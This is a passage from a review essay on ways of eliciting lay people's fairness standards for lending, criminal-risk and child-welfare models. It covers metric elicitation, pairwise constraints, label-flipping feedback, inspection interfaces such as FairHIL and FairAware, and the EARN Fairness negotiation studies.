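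Because the range keeps halving, a much more precise answer takes only a few more questions. Hiranandani and colleagues proved that no other method could do this with substantially fewer questions. They also showed that the search still ends close to the right weight if people answer wrongly when they see the two options as nearly equal. Their proofs assume that the person already has a stable standard of this form, but the search will also produce a weight for someone who has no fixed view.

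*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reported the first trial with people. Ten participants aged 25 to 28, half of whom knew nothing about machine learning, compared models for diagnosing breast cancer. Diagrams showed how many patients out of 100 each model would classify correctly and incorrectly. The program asked four questions at a time, halved the range after each set, and stopped after 20 questions, when the range was narrower than 0.05.

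The weights it recovered varied widely. One participant's answers implied that a missed cancer was less than twice as bad as a false alarm, while two others' implied that it was 31 times as bad. For six of the ten participants, it was six or seven times as bad. Participants then answered 15 more randomly chosen questions, without being told that the purpose had changed. The recovered weight matched more than 85% of these answers for nine participants and 73% for the tenth.

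The interviews afterwards support the case for inference. Everyone said that missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but nobody could say with full confidence how much worse, and the participants found it easier to compare models than to name a figure. The match rates are harder to interpret. Ali and colleagues had no baseline to compare them with, and a crude guess that missed cancers matter much more might have predicted many of the same answers. (*Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) gives the same results, apparently from the same ten people, so it doesn't count as a second test.)

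### Adding gaps between groups

The weight $w$ concerns errors in general and ignores who suffers them. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extended the method to differences between groups. For a loan model and two groups, their formula is

$$\text{Cost} = (1-\lambda)(a_1 r_1 + a_2 r_2) + \lambda(b_1 \Delta_1 + b_2 \Delta_2)$$

$r_1$ is the share refused among people who would repay, $r_2$ is the share approved among people who would not, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the gaps between the groups in $r_1$ and $r_2$. The weights $a$ express how bad each error is, the weights $b$ express how bad each gap is, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between errors and gaps. Someone who cares only about equal opportunity has a $\lambda$ of 1 and a $b_2$ of 0.

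The questions come in three batches. The first compares models that treat both groups identically, so the choices depend only on $a_1$ and $a_2$. The second compares models that make the same decision about everyone in one group, such as approving them all, but differ in how they treat the other group. These answers, together with the weights already found, reveal $b_1$ and $b_2$. In the third batch, one group gets random decisions and the other gets even worse ones, which reveals $\lambda$.

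Hiranandani and colleagues tested the procedure on randomly generated standards and recovered them closely, but they didn't try it on people. Doing so would be demanding because, at the precision they used, their formula gives several hundred questions even for two groups, and the number rises with every additional pair of groups. Many of the questions would also be about models that no bank would consider.

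The formula also leaves out some standards that people argue about. The bank model described earlier approves 56 applicants in group A and 38 in group B, but its error rates are the same in both groups. Both gaps in the formula are zero, so the model scores as perfectly fair between groups. A person who believes in demographic parity would disagree, and no choice of weights could represent her view.

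The same limit applies to a more recent study that starts from ratings, *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues, 2025). It examined a tool that American transplant surgeons have used since January 2023 when deciding whether to accept a kidney for a patient. The tool predicts how long the patient would wait for another offer and how likely the patient is to die before it comes. Eighty-three members of the public each reviewed ten donors. For each donor, they saw ten possible recipients, the tool's predictions and the surgeons' decisions, and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the tool treated older and younger patients, women and men, and Black patients and others.

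Telukunta and colleagues assumed that each rating reflected a weighted mix of three standards (independence, separation and sufficiency), and estimated the weights that best fitted the ratings. Independence requires predictions to be distributed the same way in every group. Separation requires this only among patients about whom surgeons made the same decision, and sufficiency requires surgeons to be equally likely to accept a kidney for patients with the same predictions. The estimates favoured separation and sufficiency. But both judge predictions against surgeons' decisions, so a tool that reproduced a surgeon's bias could satisfy them. A participant with a different objection, for example to predicting deaths from group statistics, would still have been assigned some mix of the three.

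### Comparing pairs of people

Jung and colleagues ask people to judge pairs of individuals instead of looking for a formula. For each pair, A and B, a person can answer that the model should treat them the same, that it should treat A at least as well as B, that it should treat B at least as well as A, or that it may treat them differently. Each answer except the last constrains the model. A panel member might insist that a nurse with a short credit history should have at least as good a chance of a loan as a salesman with a long one, without having to explain why.

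The algorithm then looks for the most accurate model that respects these constraints. If $h(x)$ is an applicant's probability of approval, and a panel member says that applicant $x'$ deserves to do at least as well as $x$, the model must satisfy

$$h(x) - h(x') \le \gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is a tolerance that the researchers set. Suppose the salesman has an 80% chance of approval, the nurse has a 50% chance, and the tolerance is 10 percentage points. The gap of 30 points is then 20 points too wide. When a panel's demands are too strict or conflict with one another, the algorithm can allow some excess, as long as the average excess stays within a second limit. It weights each pair by the share of the panel that asked for the constraint, so breaking a popular constraint uses up more of the allowance.

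The algorithm trains a model in each of many rounds, increasing the penalty after each round on pairs whose gap is too wide. The final model is a random mixture of the models from all the rounds. Jung and colleagues proved that this comes close to the best achievable accuracy if the software can solve ordinary training problems well. They also proved that, with enough people and pairs, a model that satisfies the constraints on its training data will largely satisfy them for new applicants.

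They ask people only to compare applicants, not to judge whether any one applicant should get a loan, because they separate fairness from justice. They cite the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said that the police had treated him unjustly, because they hit him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they were hitting everyone else too. Likewise, a bank that refuses every applicant satisfies every constraint that such comparisons could produce. Only the accuracy requirement prevents that outcome, so the method offers nothing to people who think the model treats everyone badly.

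In a trial, 43 undergraduates each saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data and marked the pairs they thought a model should treat equally. They could see each defendant's age, sex, race and criminal record, but not whether the defendant had reoffended. The researchers gave no guidance on fairness, so a student who thought that the police target minorities could discount a black defendant's record. Together, the students chose 1,432 pairs as constraints on the model.

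Respecting these constraints raised the model's error rate slightly for some students and much more for others. The error rate was 32% with no constraints and reached 50%, no better than a coin toss, under the most demanding ones. The number of constraints explained only part of the variation. Among students who chose about 16, error rates still differed by nearly eight percentage points. When the researchers pooled everyone's constraints, about a quarter of the constraints accounted for all the loss of accuracy.

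As Jung and colleagues point out, the students were not people affected by COMPAS, so the trial demonstrates the algorithm but can't guide the tool's use. The researchers also measured the results on the training data, so they did not check how well the constraints carried over to other defendants. Even so, this method comes closest to their aim of letting people define fairness freely, because a person's answers need not follow any recognised statistical rule.

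### How large a gap people accept

In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) also asks people for the tolerance. Ten annotators judged whether defendants in the COMPAS data were similar, comparing 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants on cards that omitted race. Shah used the majority's answers to fit a formula for how alike any two defendants are. Thirty Black and thirty white respondents then looked at pairs that the formula rated as similar, 200 pairs each, and said whether the difference between the two risk scores was acceptable.

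On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical Black respondent accepted a gap of about 0.04 and the typical white respondent about 0.06. The evidence doesn't establish a difference between the two panels, because it depends on how one summarises the answers. But both figures are well below the 0.1 that Shah used as a looser setting for comparison. Training a model to the respondents' tolerances instead of the looser setting reduced violations from 22% to 3%, while accuracy fell only from 68.1% to 67.2%.

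A further experiment exposed a loophole. Shah moved every score nine tenths of the way towards 0.5, so that scores of 0.8 and 0.3 would become 0.53 and 0.48. Violations fell to zero, but no decision changed, because every defendant stayed on the same side of the 0.5 line. The scores had only become less informative. A developer could use this trick to claim that a system meets a community's standard. The version by Jung and colleagues is harder to evade this way because it limits gaps in the chance of each decision.

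Shah also calculates how much further a bank must move applicants' scores if it acts before knowing people's standard. Suppose four applicants have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One possible standard limits the gap between the first two, and the gap between the last two, to 1/6. Another limits only the gap between the middle two, also to 1/6. A bank that knows which standard applies can meet it by moving each score by at most 1/12. A bank that doesn't know must satisfy both to be safe, which shrinks the total range from 1 to 1/2 and moves the end scores by 1/4. Asking people a few more questions first would therefore cut the largest change by two thirds.

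### Marking single decisions as unfair

The most direct way for a person to give feedback is to look at a decision and call it unfair. Taka and colleagues built both their studies around this. They used open data from the lender Home Credit, which record whether clients had difficulty repaying, and trained a model with XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many small decision trees. In the first study, they trained it on 70,000 clients and set aside another 30,000 for testing.

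Such a model learns from examples labelled "accept" or "reject". The researchers added each application that a participant judged to the training data, keeping its label if the participant marked the decision as fair and reversing it if they marked the decision as unfair. They then retrained the model, which learned from these examples as if they were further records of good and bad borrowers. The 1,000 applications that participants saw in the first study had no repayment records, so their original labels were the model's own predictions.

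Participants could also adjust the weight of each feature, and the researchers passed these weights to XGBoost when they retrained. They compared three versions of the feedback: all the marks, the "unfair" marks alone, and all the marks plus the weights.

They also built two kinds of model. A global model learned from everyone's feedback together, as a bank might do if it consulted the public. A personal model learned from only one participant and was trained again after each mark. No bank could run a separate lending policy for every member of the public, but personal models show the effect of each person's feedback without other people's feedback diluting it.

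### What 58 people changed without seeing the effects

In the first study, 58 people with no background in AI had 20 minutes to give feedback and never saw its effects. Global models became slightly fairer by some measures. Averaged over gender, marital status, age and the three versions of the feedback, the demographic parity ratio improved by about 2%. The equal opportunity difference, the gap between groups in the share of good payers approved, shrank by about 7%. Accuracy fell by at most 2.5%, from 66.6% to 65.0%.

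These are small changes to a model with large disparities. The parity ratio for age rose from 0.46 to 0.47, still far below the usual threshold of 0.8. The gap in repayment rates between approved men and approved women widened in all three versions, though it stayed small. Such conflicts between metrics are to be expected when groups repay at different rates. Taka and colleagues compared the retrained models only with the original, so they can't rule out that flipping labels at random would have had a similar effect.

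The personal models showed how much people differed. Over half of the participants improved the parity ratio for gender, but about a quarter made it worse, and most of those also worsened it for marital status and age. Participants' own age, gender and ethnicity did not explain the differences. Almost everyone improved the average odds difference for gender. This metric averages the gaps in the two rates that equalized odds compares, and the researchers suggest using it to evaluate feedback about gender.

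The feature weights give a better idea of what people had in mind. More participants adjusted car ownership than any other feature. The 39 who did so cut its weight by an average of 63%, and the 28 who adjusted gender cut its weight by an average of 73%. Those who adjusted income and property ownership wanted them to count for far more, perhaps because they were thinking about whether applicants could afford the loan. But those who adjusted marital status and age also raised those weights on average, and both are protected features, so a lender that simply followed this feedback could break the law.

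### What 66 people changed when they could see the effects

The researchers said the first group had been "flying blind", so in the second study they retrained each participant's model during the session. After every piece of feedback, participants saw the new accuracy, parity ratio and average odds difference, and they could undo their last step. They could mark decisions only as unfair, and they chose from 100 applications rather than 1,000. The researchers aimed to recruit lay people but did not exclude those with AI experience.

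Before starting, participants chose the statement that best described fairness in lending. Of the 66, 31 chose treating people the same whether or not the law protects them, 25 chose avoiding disproportionate disadvantage to legally protected groups, and 9 chose treating similar people alike. Taka and colleagues matched the most popular answer to counterfactual fairness and added a simplified test for it, which checks whether changing only an applicant's gender, age or marital status changes the decision.

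Seeing the effects did not lead to better scores. The table gives the parity ratio and accuracy of the global models in both studies.

| Global model | Gender | Marital status | Age | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, original | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 66.6% |
| Study 1, all marks | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 66.1% |
| Study 1, "unfair" marks only | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 65.0% |
| Study 1, all marks and weights | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 65.5% |
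| Study 2, original | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 69.9% |
| Study 2, "unfair" marks only | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 69.2% |
| Study 2, "unfair" marks and weights | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 68.0% |

With feature weights included, the ratio for age fell from 0.68 to 0.53, and the ratio for gender fell below 0.8. Only the ratio for marital status improved, and only when the researchers left the weights out. The ratio for age may have fallen because many participants wanted property ownership to count for more, which would hurt young applicants if fewer of them own homes.

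For age, the personal models' results differed from the global model's. The parity ratio still fell by 6 to 7% on average, but the average odds difference improved by 5 to 7%, and almost everyone's model did slightly better on the counterfactual test. The way the researchers pooled the feedback may explain part of the contrast. Everyone saw the applications in the same order, so many people marked the same ones, and the pooled data contained repeated examples, possibly with conflicting labels.

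Participants also found the task hard. On the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, they gave average scores of 17.2 for mental demand and 17.0 for effort, against 7.2 for physical demand. Seventeen complained of too much information or too little time, although 11 praised the interface as easy or clear. Many used the metrics on the screen, but 35 said they had looked through applications and relied on intuition. Taka and colleagues recommend allowing at least an hour. These results suggest that even if people find it easy to judge a single case, judging a whole model case by case is hard.

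### Whether "unfair" means "wrong"

The main objection to this method is that flipping a label changes the meaning of the participant's judgement. Suppose the bank refuses a divorced woman partly because she is divorced, and a participant marks the refusal as unfair. He may believe that she would have repaid, or he may equally think that the bank should have ignored her divorce, whatever the result. The flip records her as a good borrower in both cases. If she would have defaulted, the model has learned something false about who repays, and it may still count divorce against other applicants.

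Flipping can also produce the opposite of what a participant wants. Someone who sees a man approved and a similar woman refused may mark the man's approval as unfair because they think the woman deserved a loan too. The retrained model then learns to refuse people like him.

Taka and colleagues reply that separating unfair decisions from incorrect ones is unhelpful, because such distinctions "only serve to prioritize outcome fairness over procedural fairness". They argue that participants held several ideas of fairness at once and often objected to the features used to make a decision. They add that participants may have been reacting to biases in the data, and that the "correct" answer in lending is partly subjective.

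The reply is right that people's complaints are mixed and that the data are not a neutral standard. Some borrowers, for example, may have struggled to repay because the terms were bad. But the reply doesn't justify the flip, which turns every complaint, including one about procedure, into a claim about the outcome. The feature weights suit procedural complaints much better, since a participant can use them to say that divorce should not count. Pairwise constraints also avoid the problem, because they leave the repayment records unchanged and limit only how differently the model may treat two people.

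The same difficulty affects how researchers judge the feedback. Taka and colleagues worry that "bad actors" might deliberately make a model less fair, and they consider ignoring these people or some of their feedback. They acknowledge that what counts as bad feedback depends on the metric. A participant who lowers the parity ratio for age may be careless or malicious, or may sincerely believe that income and property should decide who gets a loan. Somebody has to choose a metric before deciding which feedback to discard, but people's judgements were supposed to settle that choice.

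## The case for interfaces that let people inspect a model

The methods that infer a person's standard start from cases or models that researchers have chosen. Some researchers in human-computer interaction think the first obstacle comes earlier, because people can't judge a system without seeing how it works. A bank's customers, for example, don't know which features its model uses or how much each one counts. On this view, the tools for inspecting a model have to change before lay people can say much about its fairness.

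### Tools made for data scientists

Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Responsible AI*, reviewed existing tools before designing their own. Google's What-If Tool lets a data scientist plot the records in a dataset, select one, change its values and see what the model would have decided. FairVis looks for unfairness to groups defined by a combination of features, such as young foreign women, and suggests which groups to examine. FairSight guides users through a whole workflow, from choosing the features to comparing one record with its nearest neighbour. Silva draws a graph of how features influence one another and the outcome. IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn are open-source toolkits for measuring and reducing bias.

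These tools require technical knowledge. FairVis offers measures such as precision and recall, and its user has to know which of them matters. A FairSight user has to specify a prediction algorithm and a "target", the outcome that the model should predict. Data scientists find this easy, but when Nakao's team tested their own interface on eight loan officers, five struggled with the idea of a target and four with the idea of a sensitive feature. Users also need to have a dataset and a model already, which loan applicants don't. Luo and colleagues point out that the tools typically include only the metrics that experts commonly use.

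Silva's designers also intended it for novices. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2022) wrote that they knew of no other tool that had been tested with people outside machine learning. Silva did not let these users fix the problems they found.

### An interface for parents and social workers

In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) designed an interface for people with no technical training and paired it with an interview. Since August 2016, staff at the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a computer-generated risk score when they decide whether to investigate a call. For the study, the researchers used synthetic records modelled on the county's data and reduced the score to "high risk" or "low risk".

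The interface has three views. The first shows two cases side by side, with the features of each and the model's prediction. The second compares one case with all the others, which appear as dots at varying distances from it. The distance between cases $p$ and $q$ is

$$d(p,q) = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i\,(q_i - p_i)^2}$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two cases' values for feature $i$, and the user sets each weight $w_i$. Someone who gives the family's race a weight of zero will see two families that differ only in race at the same point. She can then look for similar cases that received different predictions. This makes her the judge of which cases are alike, a question that metrics of individual fairness leave to whoever programs them. The third view shows how the model performs for different groups, as a bar chart with a sentence of explanation.

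Twelve people took part in video interviews of about 90 minutes, thinking aloud as they worked. Four were parents and eight were social work students, five of whom had worked as social workers. They compared the first pairs of cases without seeing the model's predictions, so that the predictions would not influence their judgements.

The interviewers also asked about three fairness standards for each of five features, including the child's age and the family's race. Participants favoured equalized odds in 40 of 60 answers, demographic parity in 26 of 60 and unawareness in 25 of 60. Unawareness means that the model should not use the feature. The participants were unanimous on only one of 14 prepared pairs of cases, in which one allegation was clearly more serious than the other.

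The interviews showed that these counts mean less than they seem to, because participants interpreted the question about demographic parity differently. Some took it to mean whether equal rates are enough for fairness, some whether fairness requires them, and some whether anyone should force the model to produce them. A questionnaire would have recorded the same "no" from two parents, though one thought a fair model need not have equal rates and the other thought adjusting the rates would be manipulation.

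Participants also gave reasons that were more specific than any metric. One student observed that fewer adults see children under five, who are not yet at school, so older children might be reported more often without being abused more often. One participant wanted the model to ignore race to keep racism out, while another wanted it to use race to correct for racism. For ethical reasons, Cheng and colleagues did not interview parents who had dealt with the county's child welfare system, so the study lacks the people with the most direct experience of the system's decisions.

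### What loan officers and data scientists looked for

*Towards Responsible AI* began with workshops at an Italian bank in autumn 2020. Six loan officers and six data scientists, in separate groups, discussed fairness and examined 1,000 real, anonymised loan applications.

The data scientists preferred group fairness, which they could measure objectively. They rarely mentioned individual fairness, and one asked, "How do we assess that two people are similar?" The loan officers cared about groups too, but concentrated on whether each individual applicant could afford the loan. One asked why someone who could afford the repayments should get a different answer for a car than for healthcare. Another, who had worked in a small-town branch, said that staff know things about customers that never reach the system.

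Nakao and colleagues then built FairHIL, an interface for both professions. It centres on a causal graph, a diagram in which lines show which features influence others, with thicker lines for stronger influence. A data scientist in the workshops explained that such a graph might show gender affecting an applicant's credit-risk level, which in turn affects the decision, and that someone then has to decide whether that route is acceptable. Users can click on a feature to see its acceptance rates, combine features to check subgroups, open individual applications and compare any two of them. An algorithm can infer the graph from the data, but lending experts need to check it because a wrong line would lead users to investigate the wrong cause.

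Eight loan officers and nine data scientists tried FairHIL in one-hour sessions, and the two groups found it about equally useful. They also differed less than they had earlier. All 17 participants liked being able to open the raw records, and all the data scientists and six of the loan officers said they would use the comparison of individual applications. The data scientists' earlier preference for groups may have partly reflected the tools they were used to.

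This study measured opinions and did not test whether anyone could find an unfair decision. Nakao and colleagues considered fairness too subjective for a measure of success. That is reasonable, but it leaves open what the users did with what they saw, and an interface can reveal a disparity to someone who sees no problem with it. One loan officer saw from the graph that age mattered more than gender or citizenship and called it "a confirmation" of experience. In the workshops, another had attributed foreigners' lower approval rate to their lower earnings and found it "nothing unusual".

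FairHIL also let data scientists choose from five metrics but showed loan officers only one, a version of demographic parity, to keep their screens simple. Both groups could build their own measures from features and arithmetic, and seven data scientists and four loan officers said they would. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, doubt that people without AI expertise could build measures this way.

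### The list of requirements

The workshops produced a list of requirements in five areas. Nakao and colleagues checked it against six tools: the What-If Tool, FairVis, FairSight, Silva, the interface by Cheng's team and FairHIL. The table gives the main requests and some that no tool met.

| Area | What the bank's staff asked for | Missing from all six tools |
|---|---|---|
| Overview of the data | Number of records, spread of values, acceptance rates, fairness metrics | How much data is missing, and where each value came from |
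| Links between features | Acceptance rates for features and their combinations, and a way to create new features | Setting one's own thresholds to change the model |
| Causal graph | The strength and direction of each link | Removing a feature or link to change the model |
| Individual cases | Comparison of similar applications, and how close each was to the cut-off | A fairness metric for a single case |
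| The model | How it works, why its makers built it that way, and who they were | Who built it |

No tool met every requirement. Most of the gaps in the table are missing functions, but two concern the people and institutions behind the model: where each value came from and who built the model. A user can learn that the credit-risk level strongly influences decisions without learning who calculated it or from what. FairHIL also has no component devoted to the modellers' reasons. Yet these facts determine whom an applicant could question about a decision. They are also easy to supply, since a bank knows who built its model and can tell users without a new visualisation.

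### An interface for loan applicants

Loan officers work for the bank, so the team also designed an interface for people affected by its decisions. Twelve people in the United States, Britain and Japan who had applied for loans joined online workshops. They discussed four invented applications, including two that were nearly identical but had opposite outcomes. Many feared that the model used information they didn't know about. They wanted a full list of its features, the weight of each and a way to compare similar applicants.

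The resulting interface lists all 26 features and explains in plain terms how the model combines them. For each application, it shows the decision, the model's confidence and a bar for each feature's weight. It also shows where the information came from, which fills one of the gaps in the table. Users can mark a decision as fair or unfair, request a human review, or drag the bars to suggest different weights. Unlike the hotline interface, it displays no fairness metrics, because the designers wanted people to form their own idea of fairness from concrete cases.

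In an online study, 388 people had 20 minutes to explore 300 decisions. The model approved foreigners at only 0.72 times the rate of citizens, a worse disparity than in the bank's own past decisions, where the ratio was 0.85. On average, 24% of the judgements on a foreigner's application were "unfair", compared with 16% on a citizen's. Yet many participants said they couldn't find any systematic errors.

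Nakao and colleagues conclude that people could detect the problem with nationality and convey it through the interface. The weights participants suggested support this less strongly. Of the 230 people who changed weights, half would have raised the approval ratio and half would have lowered it. The two halves differed over features such as credit risk and type of loan, but not significantly in the weight they gave nationality. Combining everyone's suggestions raised the ratio to 0.81, just over the usual threshold of 0.8, but the researchers didn't report the effect on the model's accuracy.

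The sample is also not fully representative of ordinary applicants. More than half of the 388 participants had experience in programming, AI or statistics, and 345 came from Europe. Participants from countries that scored as less tolerant of uncertainty on a scale of cultural values marked more decisions as unfair, but a country's score is a poor measure of any one person's values.

### How much to show

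The applicants' interface was based on eight principles from "explanatory debugging", a method in which software explains its decisions so that users can correct them. Two of the principles conflict, because an explanation should be complete but should not overwhelm the user. As a compromise, the interface listed every feature but showed an application's details only when the user selected it. Participants still rated the task's mental demand and effort as relatively high, as did users of FairHIL and, later, of the interface Taka and colleagues built from the same components.

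Leaving features out also makes participants' answers ambiguous. The hotline's records contain more than 100 features, and Cheng's team showed only some of them to keep the comparisons manageable. A participant who says that case A deserves priority over case B may have in mind a typical case with those visible features, or the average of all such cases, and an engineer would have to guess which. Even with the reduced set, participants found it hard to weigh several differences at once.

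Researchers disagree about whether it is worse for an interface to be too complex or too simple. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), which sets out criteria for interfaces in human resources, recommends charts simple enough for users with little statistical background. Luo and colleagues, who built the Fairness Explainer and Explorer for their study of negotiation, complain that earlier interfaces simplified the metrics so much that users couldn't examine the details.

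FairAware, a dashboard presented in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is meant to do both. The researchers designed it with human resources staff to examine software that suggests vacancies to job seekers. It combines four metrics into one overall score for each group, and users can click through to the details and set how much each metric counts. If a group scores 60% on one metric and 100% on another, its overall score is 80% if the two count equally and 60% if only the first one counts. A user who looks only at the overall score could miss a serious failure on one metric.

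Verheyden's team also tested whether people understand what they see, which designers had mostly taken for granted. The team writes that nobody had tested this before, though Luo and colleagues gave a ten-question test to the 18 people in their study of custom criteria. Verheyden's team recruited 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. The researchers had built known biases into synthetic data on 10,000 candidates, so they could check the participants' answers.

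Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, and those who spent longer on the task did better. But they scored poorly on a test of how the dashboard works, with a median of 40% after a tutorial and 43% after the tasks. Participants who felt they understood the metrics tended to be those who were already familiar with them, not those who scored well. Verheyden and colleagues conclude that such tools need built-in checks of users' understanding before people use them for higher-stakes decisions.

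These results support a limited role for lay inspectors. They can notice that older candidates get fewer suggestions without knowing how the software calculates the score. Choosing between metrics or weighting them requires more understanding than most participants had after about an hour.

Privacy also limits what these interfaces can show. To protect candidates, FairAware shows results only for groups and hides those for very small groups. But FairHIL's users valued individual records, and people in the applicants' workshops wanted to compare similar cases. A bank can't let every customer browse other customers' finances. It could offer synthetic records, as Cheng's team did, but then users would not be inspecting the bank's actual decisions.

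All these interfaces explain fairness through charts and prepared text. A language model could instead answer questions that a refused applicant asks in her own words, but its explanations might also be unfair. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) measures whether models justify decisions differently for different demographic groups, for example in length, tone, hedging or vocabulary complexity. Two applicants could receive the same decision, but one might get a clear reason and the other a vague one. A bank would need to test the explanations as well as the lending model.

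### Inspection without influence

The main objection to these interfaces is that they let people look at a model but not change it. During the workshops for FairHIL, a loan officer looked at the causal graph and asked whether users could remove gender from it, which they couldn't. The bank's staff asked for several ways to adjust the model, but Nakao and colleagues had ruled such changes out of scope. In their comparison of six tools, only the What-If Tool, which Google made for data scientists, let users adjust a model's weights or remove features.

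The applicants' interface went further and offered a "suggest changes" button, but the suggestions had no effect while people were using it, and the researchers calculated the effects afterwards. Similarly, FairAware users can object to a link in its causal graph, but their objection changes nothing elsewhere in the dashboard. When they adjust the importance of the metrics, the fairness score changes, but the software still suggests the same vacancies to the same people.

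This is a defect by the designers' own standards. The principles of explanatory debugging also require that users can act on an explanation, undo their changes and see the effects of their feedback step by step, and that the system honours that feedback. Nakao and colleagues acknowledge that their prototype did not meet all of these requirements. If a system doesn't meet them, a user can't learn from her mistakes, and she may believe she has influenced the system when it has not used her feedback. A company could also present the button as evidence of consultation.

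Inspection can still matter when the person inspecting the model has power over the decision. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) studied parole decisions in which people saw, as they decided, how much each feature biased the AI's advice and in which direction. According to the paper, the explanations made decisions fairer, although the display depended on a fairness definition that someone had already selected. A loan officer could use FairHIL in the same way and approve an applicant whom the model had wrongly refused.

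A refused applicant has no such power, but an interface that revealed the bank's approval rates for foreigners could give her grounds to complain. Applicants would need access to the bank's actual model for this, though, and a bank has little reason to give its critics such evidence unless the law requires it.

There is also a case for withholding control for now. If half the participants suggested changes that would have widened the gap between foreigners and citizens, a bank that made every change users asked for would do some harm. But that count relies on a metric the participants had not chosen, and they made their suggestions without seeing the consequences. The second study by Taka and colleagues did show people the consequences, and the scores still didn't improve, so better feedback on the screen is not enough to make lay control safe, at least by experts' metrics. A more cautious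 design would let users try out a change on a copy of the model, see whom it helps and harms, and send it with their reasons to the bank, which would still have to be obliged to answer.

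## The case for letting people choose, negotiate and write the metrics

A bank that has to answer complaints about its model can still choose which metric to use in its answer. Some researchers want the people affected to make that choice after someone explains the options. Luo and colleagues, from the University of Glasgow and the technology company Fujitsu, make the fullest case for this in three linked studies. All three concern credit rating and use the German Credit data, a small and dated set of 1,000 loan applicants labelled as having good or bad credit. In each study, the researchers trained a simple model that predicts the label from 20 features with 76% accuracy.

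Luo and colleagues accept that people have less to do when an algorithm infers their fairness metrics from their choices, but they object that this hides the metrics. The algorithm can work out how much worse a woman finds a false refusal than a false approval, but she may never see the result. Researchers may then credit her with a standard she doesn't hold. If she doesn't know what the standard is, she can't correct it or defend it to someone who disagrees. Researchers also have to redesign the questions for each new setting, whereas an explanation of a metric is easier to reuse.

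### How EARN Fairness explains a metric

EARN stands for Explain, Ask, Review and Negotiate. Each participant first spends an hour with a researcher and an interactive tool, the Fairness Explainer and Explorer, which explains eight metrics. The researcher asks which three metrics the participant prefers, in what order, how much unfairness they would tolerate, and why. Participants later spend another hour in teams. Each team reviews the definitions, so that everyone means the same thing by each name, and then must negotiate agreement on a metric or define one that reconciles its members' preferences.

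The tool explains each metric using plain language and a bar chart, then shows how it applies to individual applicants. Each applicant is an icon, with a green background for good credit and a red one for bad credit. To explain predictive equality for age, the tool sorts the icons by age group, actual credit and predicted credit. The formula underneath uses matching coloured blocks that show the number of people in each, so users can read a probability as one number of people divided by another. Users can click on an icon to see that applicant's record, and can change a label or a prediction to see how the group metrics change.

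Luo and colleagues give real counts for one such comparison in a later version of the tool. The comparison uses 200 test applicants and checks conditional statistical parity for gender, with time in the current job as the legitimate feature. "Approved" means that the model predicts good credit, and the last row gives the totals.

| Time in current job | Men approved | Women approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
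| More than 4 years | 74 of 81 (91%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 2 points |
| 1 to 4 years | 33 of 41 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | Under 1 point |
| Less than 1 year, or unemployed | 17 of 23 (74%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 6 points |
| Everyone | 124 of 145 (86%) | 46 of 55 (84%) | 2 points |

Overall, the model approves men slightly more often than women. Among people who have been in their jobs for a similar time, it approves women at about the same rate as men or a higher one. Women's overall rate is lower because 36% of them are unemployed or new to their jobs, compared with 16% of the men. Someone who checks demographic parity and someone who checks conditional statistical parity could therefore disagree about which sex the model favours.

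### What 18 people preferred

Luo and colleagues recruited 18 people aged 18 to 47 with no background in AI. Participants could check the model for bias by age (under 25 or not), gender and foreign-worker status. Seven ranked conditional statistical parity first, and 15 had it in their top three. Six ranked counterfactual fairness first and five ranked consistency first, with both counts including two people who tied those metrics. Researchers use demographic parity more than any other metric, but no participant ranked it first and only two ranked it third.

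Supporters of conditional statistical parity wanted the bank to compare applicants in similar circumstances. One participant with a management job cared most about how the model treated other managers, and thought that mixing different jobs would introduce "another discrimination". But one woman noticed that younger and older applicants differed in credit history and employment, and said, "Age could influence this." If it does, comparing only people with the same credit history hides part of the effect of age.

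Those who preferred consistency also liked comparing similar people, but five participants worried that nobody could measure similarity objectively. Counterfactual fairness seemed to avoid that problem. The tool used a simplified test of it, which changes only one feature, such as gender, and checks whether the prediction changes. Participants found this precise and easy to grasp, but they were voting for the simplified test rather than the full definition.

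Participants also set thresholds. On average, they would accept a gap of 9 percentage points between groups and 13 points between subgroups such as young women and older men. For the two individual metrics, they wanted a score of at least 92%. Two people set the same three thresholds, but everyone else's differed. Most allowed some unfairness because they thought perfection was impossible, though two would accept no gap between groups.

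### How three teams negotiated

Luo and colleagues put people with similar preferences in different teams so that each team would have something to negotiate. All members had to approve the result. The researchers stayed out of the discussions but had a voting method ready in case a team got stuck.

Team 1 used majority votes to choose subgroup fairness over checking one feature at a time and to eliminate the least popular metrics. That left three people supporting counterfactual fairness and three supporting conditional statistical parity. They argued about their reasons only after these votes. One man objected that group metrics could give a woman a loan ahead of a man with the same income and credit score. Another replied that he would choose individual fairness only if he were selfish. They compromised by using both metrics. The bank would check its model with conditional statistical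 parity across subgroups and use counterfactual fairness to reassess anyone who complained.

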